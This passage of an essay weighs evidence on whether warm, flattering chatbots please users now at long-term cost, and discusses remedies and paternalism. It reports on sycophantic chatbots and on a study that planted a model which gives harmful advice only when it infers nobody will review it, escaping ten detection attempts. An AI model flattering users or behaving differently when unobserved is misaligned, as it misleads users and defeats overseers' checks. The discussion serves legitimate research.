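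Counting only her original preferences would prevent the change, but it would also stop a chatbot from helping her acquire a taste for opera, which she might be glad of. A weighted average of her selves' ratings, like Pettigrew's, would avoid both extremes, but the system would be helping to produce the future selves whose ratings were included.

### Trials that compare liking with later effects

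Researchers have begun to compare people's immediate reactions to chatbots with later effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how warm and personal a chatbot was. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of chatbot flattery. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared advice with casual conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether it mattered if a chatbot giving advice had information about the user.

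| Trial | Participants and duration | Comparison | At the time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, a short chat every weekday for four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Warm one 7.4 points more engaging, out of 100 | More attachment, no gain in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 Americans, a chat every other day for three weeks | Flattering or neutral chatbot | Flattering one made people feel more understood | Satisfaction with human contact 5.51 against 5.70, out of 7 |
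| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British residents, one 20-minute chat | Personal advice or talk about hobbies | Advice lowered well-being for a while | No difference after two to three weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, a daily chat for five days | Chatbot with or without information about the user | Closeness and usefulness rose daily in every group | Less comfort in asking people for advice in two of three groups |

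In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage was 4 points. This is direct evidence for the complaint about quick ratings, since ratings from the first day overstated the later advantage almost threefold. Later ratings would still have favored the warm versions, though less strongly. The result also depended on the question asked, as people found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

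While liking for the warm versions faded, signs of attachment grew. Attachment is related to dependence, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) defines as distress at separation from a chatbot and a sense of needing it. On 100-point scales, people who used a warm version were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used a cold one, and 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version, one more person fit this pattern because of its warmth.

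The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can miss something that did not make them worse off. Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement also fades in healthy friendships, but they say those friendships deepen and bring benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed.

The study compared participants' emotional and social health at the beginning and end of the month and found no benefit from warmth. But a warm chatbot left them in a slightly better mood after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100 on average, though the effect shrank. On the additive view, those better moods count even if nobody was better off when the month ended, so the result doesn't show that warmth did people no good. The comparison leaves out everything between the beginning and the end, as does the bonus in the simplest form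 of improvementism.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, flattery didn't reduce the time people spent with others, but users of the flattering chatbot felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot, and this narrower gap statistically explained 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. The fall was small, about a fifth of a point. Time with friends may have become less enjoyable, or people may have judged the same friendships by a higher standard.

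Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted when discussing a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but wanted information about equally from both. Another 500 people then tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that what people choose after a pleasant conversation may differ from what they say they want on reflection, as it does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

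The advice trial doesn't fit the pattern of pleasure now and harm later. Discussing problems with the chatbot GPT-4o made people feel worse for a while than discussing hobbies did. About three-quarters of those who got advice later said they had followed it, but they were no better off than the hobby group. Anderson and colleagues cite this result as a sign that chatbots aren't serving people well. It is weak evidence, since one conversation that brings no extra benefit hasn't done any harm.

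Akbulut and colleagues' finding about human advice is also hard to interpret. Everyone in their trial used a chatbot, so they can't say whether chatbot use made participants less comfortable asking people for advice. The group that didn't become less comfortable used a chatbot that had information from a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that this information made the chatbot seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person, but they didn't test that explanation.

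*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of using a companion chatbot with 21 days of playing word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The chatbot users wanted human company more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. None of these five trials followed people for much longer than a month, so they don't show how years of use would affect people.

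### Whether chatbots advise the better long-term option

Few tests directly measure whether a chatbot recommends what is pleasant now or what is better later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far the choices moved. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both designed to reason before answering, shifted close to the maximum in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, became more impatient when told to think of the future.

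This is a problem for users who ask for help with long-term plans, though newer models may do better. But the test measured which option the models picked for themselves, not what they would advise a person to do. Choices about a few cents are also weak evidence of how they would advise someone about a marriage.

Testing a model's advice could also miss a bad tendency. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recommend quick fixes that do harm in the long run, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. They then tried ten ways of provoking bad advice, and the model gave it no more often than a model without the hidden tendency. They could tell the two apart only by retraining a small part of each on examples of bad advice, which the model with the tendency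 picked up faster. Because the researchers planted the tendency, the study doesn't show how common it is in ordinary chatbots.

The experiments on flattery come closest to testing real advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a comparison in which several models tended to flatter people seeking advice more than human advisers did. But none of these tests followed users to find out which advice served them better.

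### Later ratings, users' own goals and outcomes over months

Proposals to correct myopia differ in which of a person's judgments they rely on, and each takes a view about time and well-being.

**Later ratings.** Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users, days or weeks afterwards, whether they regret a conversation and whether it made things clearer. This leaves the final judgment to the later self. The objection to judging nudges by later approval applies here too, because the woman who has come to love gossip won't regret it. Later ratings also rely on memory, which depends heavily on how an episode ended, so a chatbot could get better ratings by ending every conversation pleasantly.

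**Goals and limits that the user sets.** Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. This favors the user who plans over the user who is tempted in the moment. But they also want users to be able to overrule the chatbot or change its role at any time, which makes the coach a weak commitment device. A short delay before the change takes effect might help, as it does with apps. If a user sets a goal in January and has abandoned it by June, the chatbot would have to judge whether she had changed her mind or was giving in to temptation, and a single message may not be enough to tell.

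Judging an AI system by its users' outcomes over months assumes different things about well-being depending on what developers measure. Adding up reports of mood fits the additive view, at least for hedonists. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire that Anderson and colleagues recommend for studies, asks for a person's overall judgment of her life. Tracking progress towards her goals is closer to Kauppinen's view, but it doesn't record who did the work. A chatbot could write a woman's novel for her or coach her while she wrote it, and she might report the same progress and satisfaction either way. Kauppinen would think the life in which she wrote it herself was better. An additive theorist might expect the difference to show up in how she felt, and Denton and colleagues cite research in which people who handed over the main part of a task felt the result was less their own.

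Training on long-term outcomes also takes a lot of resources. The least demanding method Anderson and colleagues describe scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's side. A more demanding method trains a program to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding compares whole series of conversations by their results. The first method brings back the original problem unless someone checks that people who get such replies fare better.

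### Whether this would be paternalistic

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has asked for a coach, but late one night she wants only comfort. A chatbot that keeps challenging her puts her earlier wishes, or its developer's idea of her good, above what she is asking for now. Critics call this paternalism, or interfering with someone against her will for her own benefit. The developer would also have to choose between accounts of well-being on which philosophers and cultures disagree, and apply that choice to millions of people. Denton and colleagues share this worry, and don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare.

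Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode they propose is optional. A chatbot that disagrees with the user would briefly explain why, referring to her own goals or to the evidence, and she could overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want someone to audit those too.

This answers most of the objection, but it limits what the mode can do. Like other commitment devices, it won't appeal to people who overestimate their self-control, so those who would gain most may never switch it on.

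Defenders can add that ordinary training isn't neutral either, since it favors the user's present self. Critics can accept this but reply that giving someone what she asks for doesn't override her. The defenders' case is stronger when the chatbot has shaped what she asks for. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot made participants want more AI companionship. Simply deferring to a wish that the system helped create doesn't show much respect for the user's autonomy.

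Opt-in modes work least well for people who are losing touch with reality. Anderson and colleagues want chatbots in a well-being mode to look for warning signs, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress and lost sleep. The chatbot would slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode before suggesting outside help. But someone convinced that the chatbot is helping her make a great discovery probably won't have chosen that mode. To reach her, companies would have to monitor private conversations by default. This would be mildly paternalistic, though many people would accept it for the same reason they would want a friend to step in.
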